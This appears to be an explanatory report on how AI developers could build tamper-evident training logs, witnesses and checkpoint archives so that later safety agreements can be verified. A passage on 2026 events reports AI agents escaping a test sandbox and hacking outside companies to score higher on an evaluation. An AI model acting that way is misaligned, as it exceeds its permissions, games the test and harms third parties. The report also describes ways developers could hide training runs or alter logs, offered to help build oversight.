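# What AI developers can build now so that compliance with later safety agreements can be checked

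## What it means for compliance to be checkable later

Verification means finding out whether a party has kept an agreement. The term comes from arms control, where states that did not trust each other needed better evidence than the other side's assurances. In AI, the agreements would bind the companies that build the most capable models, or the states that host them. A company might promise, for example, to keep its models below a certain size or to let outsiders test a model before training it further. Years later, it may have to show that it kept the promise, and some of the evidence it needs will exist only if somebody recorded it at the time.

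*Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that published principles would not earn developers much trust, and that developers should make claims about their work that outsiders could check and hold them to. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, compares the problem to a parent checking whether a child has brushed their teeth and to a state checking whether a nuclear-armed rival is keeping a treaty. AI is much closer to the treaty case because the industry is enormous, the technology is complicated, and both companies and states have reasons to hide what they are doing. Harack thinks verification is possible but far from trivial.

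### Terms and a running case

The Prover is the party that must show it complied, usually the AI developer. The Verifier is the party that checks, which might be a regulator, an auditor or a rival state. Neither term implies that a party is honest or dishonest, and an honest Prover can still fail to show compliance because it lacks evidence.

Most of what a Prover has to account for is computing. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing the weights. Training and inference can happen on the same chips in the same building, which is much of what makes compliance difficult to check. The amount of computing a training run uses is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition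 or a multiplication. During a run, developers save checkpoints, copies of the model's state partway through, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. An outsider can also test a checkpoint long after the run has ended.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 AI chips promises that from January 2027 no training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP without an outside safety test. In 2029, a regulator asks it to prove that it kept this promise. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is below its advertised speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The whole cluster then performs 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches the limit in 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. These figures are illustrative, and the limit is a round number, not an estimate of where danger begins.

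Over 2027 and 2028, the cluster could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, some 25 times the limit. A violation might therefore use every chip for a month, which somebody would probably notice. It might instead use 4,000 chips, 4% of the cluster, for the full two years, which would probably be harder for the regulator to detect.

The wording of the promise also leaves unclear what counts as one run. Suppose the developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stops, and some months later trains the same weights with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This could be one run over the limit or two runs under it, and a real agreement would have to specify which. In this report's running example, all the computing that went into a model's weights counts as one run, because otherwise a developer could stay compliant by pausing between rounds of training.

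### Checking before, checking after

The safety test in the running case is a check before the act. The developer pauses training just short of 10^26 FLOP, gives an outside tester the latest checkpoint, and resumes once the test is done. This can catch a dangerous model before it grows more capable, but it covers only the runs that the developer discloses.

The regulator's request in 2029 is a check after the fact. It can cover runs that nobody mentioned, but it can prevent violations only by deterring developers who expect it, and it depends entirely on what evidence survives from 2027 and 2028. If a run did cross the limit, the regulator also needs to establish that the safety test came first. A test report is weak evidence of that if the developer could have entered the date itself.

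Verification is different from transparency, which means publishing information. Published information can be false, or true but irrelevant to the claim being checked. A developer could publish two hundred pages on its training practices without helping the regulator rule out a hidden training run. It could also prove one narrow claim while publishing almost nothing. Verification also differs from monitoring, which is continuous observation of something such as a building's power draw. Monitoring produces data that somebody still has to compare with a particular claim.

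Enforcement is what follows a finding of breach, such as a fine, a blocked release or a rival's withdrawal from a treaty. Its severity doesn't affect whether anyone can detect the breach. A voluntary pledge with no penalty may be easier to check than a statute that threatens heavy fines for something no inspector could find.

### Correct, complete and disclosable

To settle the regulator's question, evidence must first be correct, meaning that the records match what happened. Forgery is the obvious threat to this.

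The evidence must also be complete, which is harder. If a developer hands over flawless records of forty training runs, all below the limit, the regulator can be sure about those forty but still can't tell whether there was a forty-first. A promise never to do something is a claim about everything the developer did, so the evidence has to cover all of the chips for the whole period. On the figures above, a gap of 4% is large enough to hide a violation.

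Finally, the Prover must be able to disclose the evidence without revealing secrets such as model weights, training methods and customer data. Verifiers also have secrets to protect. Harack points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a Prover who has seen the tests can train a model to pass them.

Completeness and secrecy conflict, because a developer that gave the regulator a copy of everything it had would keep nothing secret. Much of the technical work in the field aims to reduce this conflict. In one approach, both sides inspect a piece of checking code, the code runs on the Prover's private data, and the Verifier sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,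 have demonstrated this. Harack judges the hardware protections behind such methods good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not count on them against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break in.

Harack describes a scheme for running checks years later, in which the Prover's hardware produces commitments while it computes. A commitment is a published value that binds a party to data it has not revealed. Later, in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, the Verifier uses the commitments to confirm that the Prover has brought the original, unaltered data before the checks run. The scheme works only if the commitments date from the time of the computation, so a developer that starts making them in 2029 cannot use them to prove anything about what it computed in 2027.

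### What developers have promised so far

The promises of 2026 are much looser than the one in the running case. They began after an accident that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed on 21 July. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

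A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not commit the signatories or their employers to anything. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down immediately.

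In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out a three-step plan. Amodei was convinced that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and was alarmed by the OpenAI incident. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they could verify compliance. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece,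 2026), Altman replied that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was heading for a stock market listing. Verification answers part of this complaint because outsiders who can check a promise don't have to trust the motives of whoever made it, though someone still has to decide what the promise should be.

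The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, followed on 29 September. The chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists four things companies should have: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks by their models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to confirm that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

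The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

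Some of these commitments would be much easier for an outsider to check than others. An outsider could use the public record to check whether a company had announced a roadmap by New Year's Eve, and would need to see only one contract to confirm that it had hired an auditor. It would be much harder to establish whether adequate standards were "in place" on 31 January, because the standards are internal. None of the accord's four parts limits computing or requires companies to keep records of training runs.

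A few days before the companies settled those dates, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without restraint, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic also took some first steps of its own, including a delay in training. Even to confirm this one delay, a competitor would need evidence of what Anthropic's chips were doing in those weeks.

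### The argument for building early

The argument that developers should prepare evidence for an agreement that does not exist rests on three premises, all open to dispute: an agreement may come, some of the evidence will be impossible to recreate afterwards, and the burden of recording it now is small compared with its possible value later.

A safety agreement looks more plausible than it did before July 2026, because some of the people it would bind are asking for one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that US legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. However, the White House might not welcome a new law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that at the accord's launch the vice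 president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The companies are also in what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone.

The case for preparing now requires only a fair chance of a binding agreement, even if a sceptic can reasonably conclude that none is close. The dilemma also exists partly because verification is lacking, since a company has less to fear from slowing down if it can see that its rivals have slowed too. Harack adds that customers and foreign buyers may want proof of how a developer behaves, whether or not any government demands it.

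The claim about lost evidence is the strongest of the three, though it does not hold for every kind of evidence. In 2029 the developer can repeat an old computation if it still has the code, data and settings, and it can hand over an old checkpoint for testing. But if nobody kept records, it cannot find out how much power it used in March 2027 or what 4,000 particular chips were doing that month. By then it may have scrapped the chips, and the engineers who ran them may have left.

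One reply is that a Verifier has other sources of evidence. Even *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with an interest in the matter because it builds verification tools, describes technical schemes that rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. An objection that is harder to answer is that a developer in charge of its own recording can falsify the records from the first day. That is true, but early recording still makes lying harder, provided the developer has to fix its records in 2027 in a form it cannot later alter without detection. A developer that assembles its records in 2029 already knows what the regulator is asking, while one that fixes them in 2027 has to lie before it knows, and then keep everything it records for the next two years consistent with the lie.

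The cost of recording depends on what a developer records. A fingerprint of a file takes up a few dozen bytes, however large the file is. Storing the file itself can take far more space. A single checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Fitting sensors throughout a data centre takes engineering time as well as equipment. Recording also creates risks. An archive of training secrets is an attractive target for thieves, and because records can prove violations as well as compliance, a developer's lawyers may prefer not to have them.

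The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows what an agreement will require. Proposals differ in kind as well as in strictness. The running case limits computing, while a confidential Anthropic draft obtained by Politico would have the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Even perfect records of chip time would do little to settle a dispute about expected deaths. Amodo gives three more examples of claims a Verifier might check: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them is one that passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. The firm says the list is provisional and asks companies and governments which claims matter most.

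An inequality shows how much this weakens the argument. Let p be the chance that an agreement comes, q the chance that it calls for the kind of evidence the developer recorded, V the value of being able to prove compliance, and c the cost of recording. Recording is worth it when c < p × q × V. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2 (both invented numbers), the developer should spend up to 6% of V. Fingerprints and job logs would probably cost far less than that, but an expensive instrument that serves only one possible rule might well cost more. Much of the benefit of proof goes to the public and to rival companies, so a developer that counts only its own share will record too little.

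Developers don't yet know the terms of later agreements, so they have reason to prioritize records that would be useful under several different rules. Amodo draws the same distinction between general-purpose tools and tools that fit a single claim, and describes its aim as "radical optionality", which means keeping many possible schemes open instead of committing to one. A record of which code ran on which chips, and when, would help check compliance with a computing limit, an inference-only rule or a speed limit on automated research. Saved checkpoints would help even with a harm-based rule, because testers could later use them to measure dangers that nobody had thought to measure in 2027.

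Harack expects that a first set of checks could run on existing technology, but that a robust system will take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If governments waited until they signed an agreement in 2028 to start building that system, they would be least able to check compliance in the agreement's first years.

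## Logs that reveal later alteration

A tamper-evident log is a list of records whose keeper cannot change, delete or reorder an old entry without leaving a mismatch that an outsider can find. The keeper adds new entries at the end and corrects a mistake by adding another entry, leaving the original in place. In the running case, the developer would log every training run in 2027 and 2028, and in 2029 the regulator would want to know whether anyone had later changed an entry.

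A tamper-evident log reveals later changes but doesn't prevent them. A tamper-proof log would be impossible to alter. No developer can offer one on its own machines, because whoever controls the disks can overwrite them. Companies sometimes call their logs tamper-proof anyway. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to list the software for its AI servers in a "cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log", although the cryptography in such logs only detects changes. Encryption hides what a record contains, but the log's keeper can still swap one encrypted record for another. Tamper evidence also doesn't make a record accurate. If an engineer enters the wrong number of chips, the log can reveal later changes to that number but not the original error.

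### Hashes, chains and trees

These logs are built from hashes, which are short values computed from files. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the regulator has held a hash since 2027, and the developer produces a file with the same hash in 2029, the regulator can be confident that it is the original file.

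A plain list of hashes would not be enough, because the keeper could replace an entry and its hash together. A hash chain makes this harder by feeding each hash into the next. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a ledger for training runs, uses this formula, in which ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

h_t = SHA-256(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and someone changes entry 400. Then h_400 changes, which changes h_401, and so on up to h_1000. Anyone who wrote down the old h_1000 can tell that the log has been altered. But checking entry 400 requires recomputing the 600 links after it.

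A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter proofs. Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D. The keeper hashes each entry, hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together to get a single value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the keeper provides C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, combines the result with the two supplied hashes in the same way, and checks that the final value equals the root.

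That proof took two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Proving that one entry is included in a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts the chance of undetected manipulation in a log of N entries at no more than N × 2^−κ, where κ measures the strength of the hash. For a million entries and κ = 128, the usual figure for SHA-256, that is about 3 × 10^−33. The bound holds only if someone keeps the roots outside the log.

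### Publishing and dating a commitment

A developer that keeps its roots private can change entry 400, recompute everything that depends on it, and produce a log as consistent as the original. To rule this out, each root has to be stored where the developer cannot later change it. The root then commits the developer to every entry beneath it.

The developer might compute the root every evening, sign it, and send it to outsiders who record when they received it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who issued the root but not when. The developer could sign a root in 2028 and date it 2027, so a trustworthy date has to come from the recipients' records.

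The recipient could be an auditor, the regulator or a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy so that no single party can rewrite it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that gathers a training pipeline's log entries into a Merkle tree and posts only the root on a blockchain. *OVIG* (2026) does the same for a model's training data and starting weights. A root is 32 bytes however many entries it covers, and publishing it does not publish the entries.

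A timestamp shows only the latest date at which a record could have been made. If the regulator received a root on 31 March 2027, everything under it existed by then but could be older. A timestamped report can therefore prove that the safety test took place by a certain day, but not that the run was still below 10^26 FLOP on that day, which depends on the run's own entries. Publishing a root once a day also gives the developer up to a day to rewrite new entries, so the developer should log the start of a run when it starts, before there are any results to hide.

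### What to log for a training run

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts that a developer can record about a training run and tie to the finished model, including the versions of the data and code, the settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and hashes of the outputs. To make compliance with a limit on computing checkable, the developer would also need to log which individual chips it used and who approved the run.

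| What the developer logs | What it could help settle in 2029 |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the training code, data and settings | Whether the files it now presents are the ones it declared at the time |
| Hash of the weights the run started from | Whether two runs are really one run with a pause |
| Hash of each checkpoint, with its step number | Whether a checkpoint offered for testing is the original |
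| Chip identifiers, with start, stop and pause times | How much computing the run could have used |
| Approvals, and the hash of any safety test report | Who allowed the run to continue, and on what evidence |

If each log entry includes the hash of the weights the run started from, the regulator can see when two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP were done in sequence on the same model, and can count them as one run. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a similar method, in which the record of each step in making a model contains the hashes of the records for that step's inputs, so a reader can trace the model back to its data.

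How often developers should log checkpoints depends on the training run. *SciCheck* (2026) commits to a checkpoint after every epoch, a full pass through the training data. Large language models are typically trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would need to commit to a checkpoint every few hours or few thousand steps. Hashing a checkpoint takes little compute. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor core would take about 33 minutes to hash a two-terabyte checkpoint, but 100 cores working on separate chunks would take 20 seconds.

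Hashing does not hide a value that others can guess. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a training run's size in FLOP, rounded to three significant digits. There are only about 2,700 such numbers between 10^24 and 10^27, and a competitor with a laptop could hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. To prevent such guessing, the developer can add 32 random bytes to each value in the training log before hashing it, and reveal those bytes only with the value. Each entry needs its own random bytes because proving that an entry is in a Merkle tree reveals the hash of its neighbour. If both entries used the same bytes, whoever received the proof could guess the neighbour's value too.

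### Entries that were false from the start

These logs don't help if the developer lies when it first writes an entry. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its ledger shows whether the records are intact, not whether the computation was carried out correctly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker who controls the training environment can obtain valid signed records for a corrupted run. Outsiders can often check ordinary software by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes, but this doesn't work for AI training, because small differences in how chips order their arithmetic accumulate and two runs of the same procedure give different weights. Checking whether a logged run took place requires repeating or proving parts of it, which is a separate technique.

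Logs are harder to falsify when someone other than the developer writes the entries. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform built to do this. A customer submits data, a model and settings, and the platform runs the training, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But these were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and customers could not run their own code because it might have falsified the record. Leading developers would find that restriction hard to accept, since much of their work is writing new training code.

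*Atlas* leaves developers more freedom by running the training code inside a protected area of the processor, which signs the record with its own key. Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead of less than 8% on small fine-tuning jobs. An 8% overhead would be equivalent to 8,000 chips in the running case, but the small tests are a poor guide to overhead at that scale, because most of it came from producing the records. The scheme's security depends on the hardware, and support for AI chips, as opposed to ordinary processors, was still limited.

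### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest keeper can also maintain two versions of the log and show them to different readers, which engineers call a split view. It might show the regulator a version in which a run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and its auditor one in which the same run used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each version is internally consistent, so the regulator and auditor won't notice the discrepancy until they compare roots.

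An outside party, called a witness, can defend against this by countersigning the log's roots and refusing to countersign two that conflict. The witness relies on a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. When a log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of the four new entries. The keeper gives the witness that combined hash, and the witness hashes it together with the old root it already holds and checks the result against the new root. If the keeper had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the witness still only has to store the latest root.

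Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses do not read the entries, which is an advantage for an AI developer with secrets to protect. Mih (2026), in a draft internet standard, describes an arrangement that would suit such a developer. The operator keeps its own log and sends signed roots to outside witnesses, who check that each root is consistent with the last.

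The number of witnesses matters less than the overlap between the groups that sign. Valsorda gives the example of a log with ten witnesses whose readers accept any root with three signatures. The keeper could show one version to three witnesses and a different version to the other seven. To rule this out, the people who inspect the log's contents need to see signatures from at least eight witnesses, because any group of eight must share a member with any group of three. The two groups may share only one witness, so the check still depends on that witness being honest.

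Witnesses also have to be independent of the Prover. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but that one team is responsible for the whole network. That team, TrustFabric, works at Google, itself a leading AI developer. A log of AI training would need witnesses from elsewhere, and the work is light enough that a regulator, a university and a rival company could each run one.

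### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, a certificate shows that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and one bad authority can endanger everyone. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that a team led by Google responded in 2013 with public logs in which authorities disclose the certificates they issue. Browsers now generally reject a certificate that lacks proof of submission to such logs.

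Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for a numerical internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a large network company, without its permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare acted on them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare runs logs and a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most of the software that uses this kind of certificate doesn't require logging.

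This precedent only partly fits AI. Website owners have a reason to search the public logs for false certificates in their names, but a developer's private training log might have no outside reader until 2029. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that even with public logs, people often check that the log's keeper is behaving properly but forget to check the entries. AI also has no equivalent of the browsers that make an unlogged certificate useless on most of the web. A model from an unlogged training run works as well as any other, so finding such runs depends on accounting for all the developer's computing.

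Cost is a smaller obstacle. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reported that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt was spending close to seven figures a year on its older logs, each with a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. A newer design stores the log as plain files. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, estimates that a log of this kind costs $10,000 a year to run, including the server and bandwidth. Many of these logs contain more than two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. A developer with a million one-kilobyte entries would need to store only one gigabyte, and would spend far more on connecting the log to its training systems than on running it.

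Certificate logs have often failed, mostly by accident. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases a log issued inconsistent roots, which is also what a split view would produce. Two of the 23 failures happened because operators mixed up test and live systems, two were caused by cosmic rays, and only one by a security breach. *How CT Logs Fail* describes how one flipped bit made the Yeti 2022 log unusable.

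A single private log would be risky for an honest developer, because the regulator could not easily tell a flipped bit from a deliberate edit. Chrome treats nearly every log incident as equivalent to intentional misbehaviour, according to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, and requires proof from several logs so that losing one does little harm. An AI developer could likewise send its entries to two or more logs under separate management. Ordinary backups don't solve the problem, because restoring one deletes any entries the log has signed for since the backup was made, which looks like tampering.

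### Logs already in use for AI

Some AI companies now use logs of this kind for running models, though not for training them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that a user's phone checks the software on Meta's AI server against a third party's ledger before connecting. Cloudflare keeps that ledger, and according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), it includes server images and hashes of the prompts that instruct the model. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware Apple uses for the service, a useful precedent for logging chip identifiers.

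The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and found that its logging "relies on a centralized honest party", the weakness that independent witnesses are meant to remove. The firm also found that one of the log checks might fail silently.

Logging of training is less advanced. *Atlas* and *AIBoMGen* are prototypes, tested on models far smaller than the one in the running case. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence about training, including the amount of computing used, as a direction for future research. The main difficulty is making sure that what enters the log is true. The log itself is easier to build. Valsorda added one to an existing service, with witnesses and privacy protections, in under 500 lines of code.

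### An edit in 2028

Suppose the developer's scheduling software logs a run on 50,000 chips from 1 March to 9 May 2027. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the run uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. No outside tester sees the model. In 2028 a manager notices the violation, changes the recorded size to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and moves the end date back to 22 April so that the chip count and running time match the new figure.

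If the roots never left the company, the manager can recompute them all and the regulator will see nothing wrong. But if outsiders received a root on the evening of 9 May 2027, the root recomputed from the edited entry will not match it. The manager might give the regulator a substitute root for that date, but it would lack the witnesses' signatures. The regulator would therefore detect the edit by checking a proof of well under a kilobyte.

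The regulator would know that the entry had changed, but not what it originally contained. The developer might claim that a disk failure had corrupted the original. An outsider can't distinguish losing the original from refusing to produce it, and Valsorda makes the same point about a lost encryption key. Because destroying the original would otherwise be safer for the developer than editing it, an agreement would need to state in advance that an entry the developer can't match to its root counts against the developer.

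The log would not catch a manager whose original entry on 9 May 2027 was the false figure of 9 × 10^25. That lie would be harder to maintain, because the manager would have to explain what 50,000 chips did for 17 days, and any checkpoints logged after 22 April would contradict the claimed end date. The regulator could use those contradictions only if somebody had kept the checkpoint files as well as their hashes.

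## Which records to keep, for how long, and who holds them

Retention means keeping a record readable and available for a stated period. It is a separate task from logging, because a hash can confirm a file only if somebody still has it. Suppose a developer hashes a checkpoint in March 2027 and deletes it in 2028 to free disk space. The regulator can still show that some file existed, but nobody can test the model or repeat any of its training.

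Companies make backups to recover from failures and often overwrite them within weeks or months, but a retained record may have to outlast the staff and software that produced it. A checkpoint from 2027 is of little use in 2029 without the code that loads it, so the developer has to keep that code too.

### Records and the questions they answer

The training transcript takes up far more space than the other records, which are mostly documents and database entries. It consists of the code, data references, settings and checkpoints needed to repeat a run.

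| Record | Question it could answer in 2029 | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | How large was each declared run, and what could the model do at each stage? | Usually nobody |
| Evaluation results, with the test questions and model version | What did the developer know about the model's dangers, and when? | The outside tester |
| Safety decisions, with names, reasons and dissents | Who let a run pass 10^26 FLOP, and had they seen a test report? | Board members |
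| Incident reports | Did the developer learn of a problem and carry on regardless? | The agency that received the report |
| Access logs | Who copied the weights, and could anyone have trained them further elsewhere? | A cloud provider, if it hosts the files |
| Chip purchase and rental records | How many chips did the developer have? | Sellers, cloud providers and lenders |

A record is harder to falsify when someone outside the developer has a copy. If a developer left 4,000 chips out of its purchase records, the seller's accounts would still show them. Outsiders rarely see training transcripts, so those are easier to falsify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme that needs both purchase records and records of what the chips did. The developer keeps a registry of its chips' work, and the verifier checks it, partly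 by re-running some of that work. The developer then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Without purchase records, the verifier can check the declared runs but can't tell how many other chips the developer had.

Records of failed and abandoned runs belong in the archive too. Engineers have little reason to keep them, but a run could pass 10^26 FLOP before anyone abandons it, and the promise in the running case also covers failed runs.

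### What checkpoints cost to store

For a model with one trillion weights, a full checkpoint takes about 14 terabytes (TB), or 14 bytes per weight. In a common setup, two of those bytes hold the working copy of the weight, four hold a more precise copy, and eight hold two running averages that the training algorithm uses to update the weight. The working copies alone take 2 TB.

In the running case, the full cluster takes about 29 days to reach the limit. Saving a checkpoint every hour produces 29 × 24 = 696 checkpoints. Complete checkpoints would take up 9.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB), and the weights alone would take up 1.4 petabytes. Amazon has long listed its slowest archive storage at about $1 per terabyte per month in the United States. At that rate, storing the complete checkpoints costs about $117,000 a year, and storing only the weights costs about $17,000. At an assumed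 $2 per chip-hour, the run itself costs about $139 million, so storing every complete checkpoint for a year adds less than 0.1%.

Saving less often is cheaper still, but each gap then contains more computing that a checker would have to repeat in one piece.

| Full checkpoint saved | Storage | Cost per year | Computing between checkpoints | Time for 1,000 chips to repeat one gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
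| Every hour | 9.7 petabytes | $117,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 days |
| Every day | 406 TB | $4,900 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 days |
| Every week | 56 TB | $670 | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 700 days |

If the developer saves a checkpoint once a week, almost a quarter of the computing that the promise allows can happen between one checkpoint and the next. A tester would also struggle to find out what the model could do just before it reached the limit, because the last checkpoint might be a week old. The developer can reduce this problem by also saving a checkpoint whenever it pauses a run, changes the data or hands the model to a tester.

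If a developer keeps only the weights, testers can still measure the model's abilities, but nobody can resume training from exactly the same state without the running averages. A reasonable compromise is to save the weights every hour and a full checkpoint every day, which takes 1.7 petabytes and costs about $21,000 a year.

The interval between checkpoints should be based on the amount of computing done rather than on time. A run on 4,000 chips takes 25 hours to do what the full cluster does in one, so saving every hour would produce 25 times as many checkpoints for the same amount of training. If the cluster spent all of 2027 and 2028 on models of this size, saving a full checkpoint every 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP would fill about 245 petabytes of storage and cost $2.9 million a year.

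Keeping the training text adds little storage. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A trillion-weight model that uses every weight for every token reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that text takes up 67 TB, less than five full checkpoints. Video would take up far more. Cloud companies charge to retrieve archived data and send it elsewhere, often tens of dollars per terabyte, but the total should be small because a regulator would normally ask for only a few checkpoints.

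### What AI laws require

Current AI laws require developers to keep much less than this. California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, like the running case, counts later rounds of training towards the total. Developers must publish certain safety documents, and if they redact trade secrets or sensitive security details, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty doesn't cover job logs or checkpoints, so a developer could comply with it after deleting the records that show how many operations a run used, even though that number determines whether the law applies. SB 53 does task the state's Department of Technology with recommending updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and with considering whether outsiders could verify which developers and models they cover.

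New York at first required more. According to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), the version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep their safety protocols, including every revision, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that version and adopts California's rule almost word for word. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier Senate draft would have helped the regulator in the running case much more, because it required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

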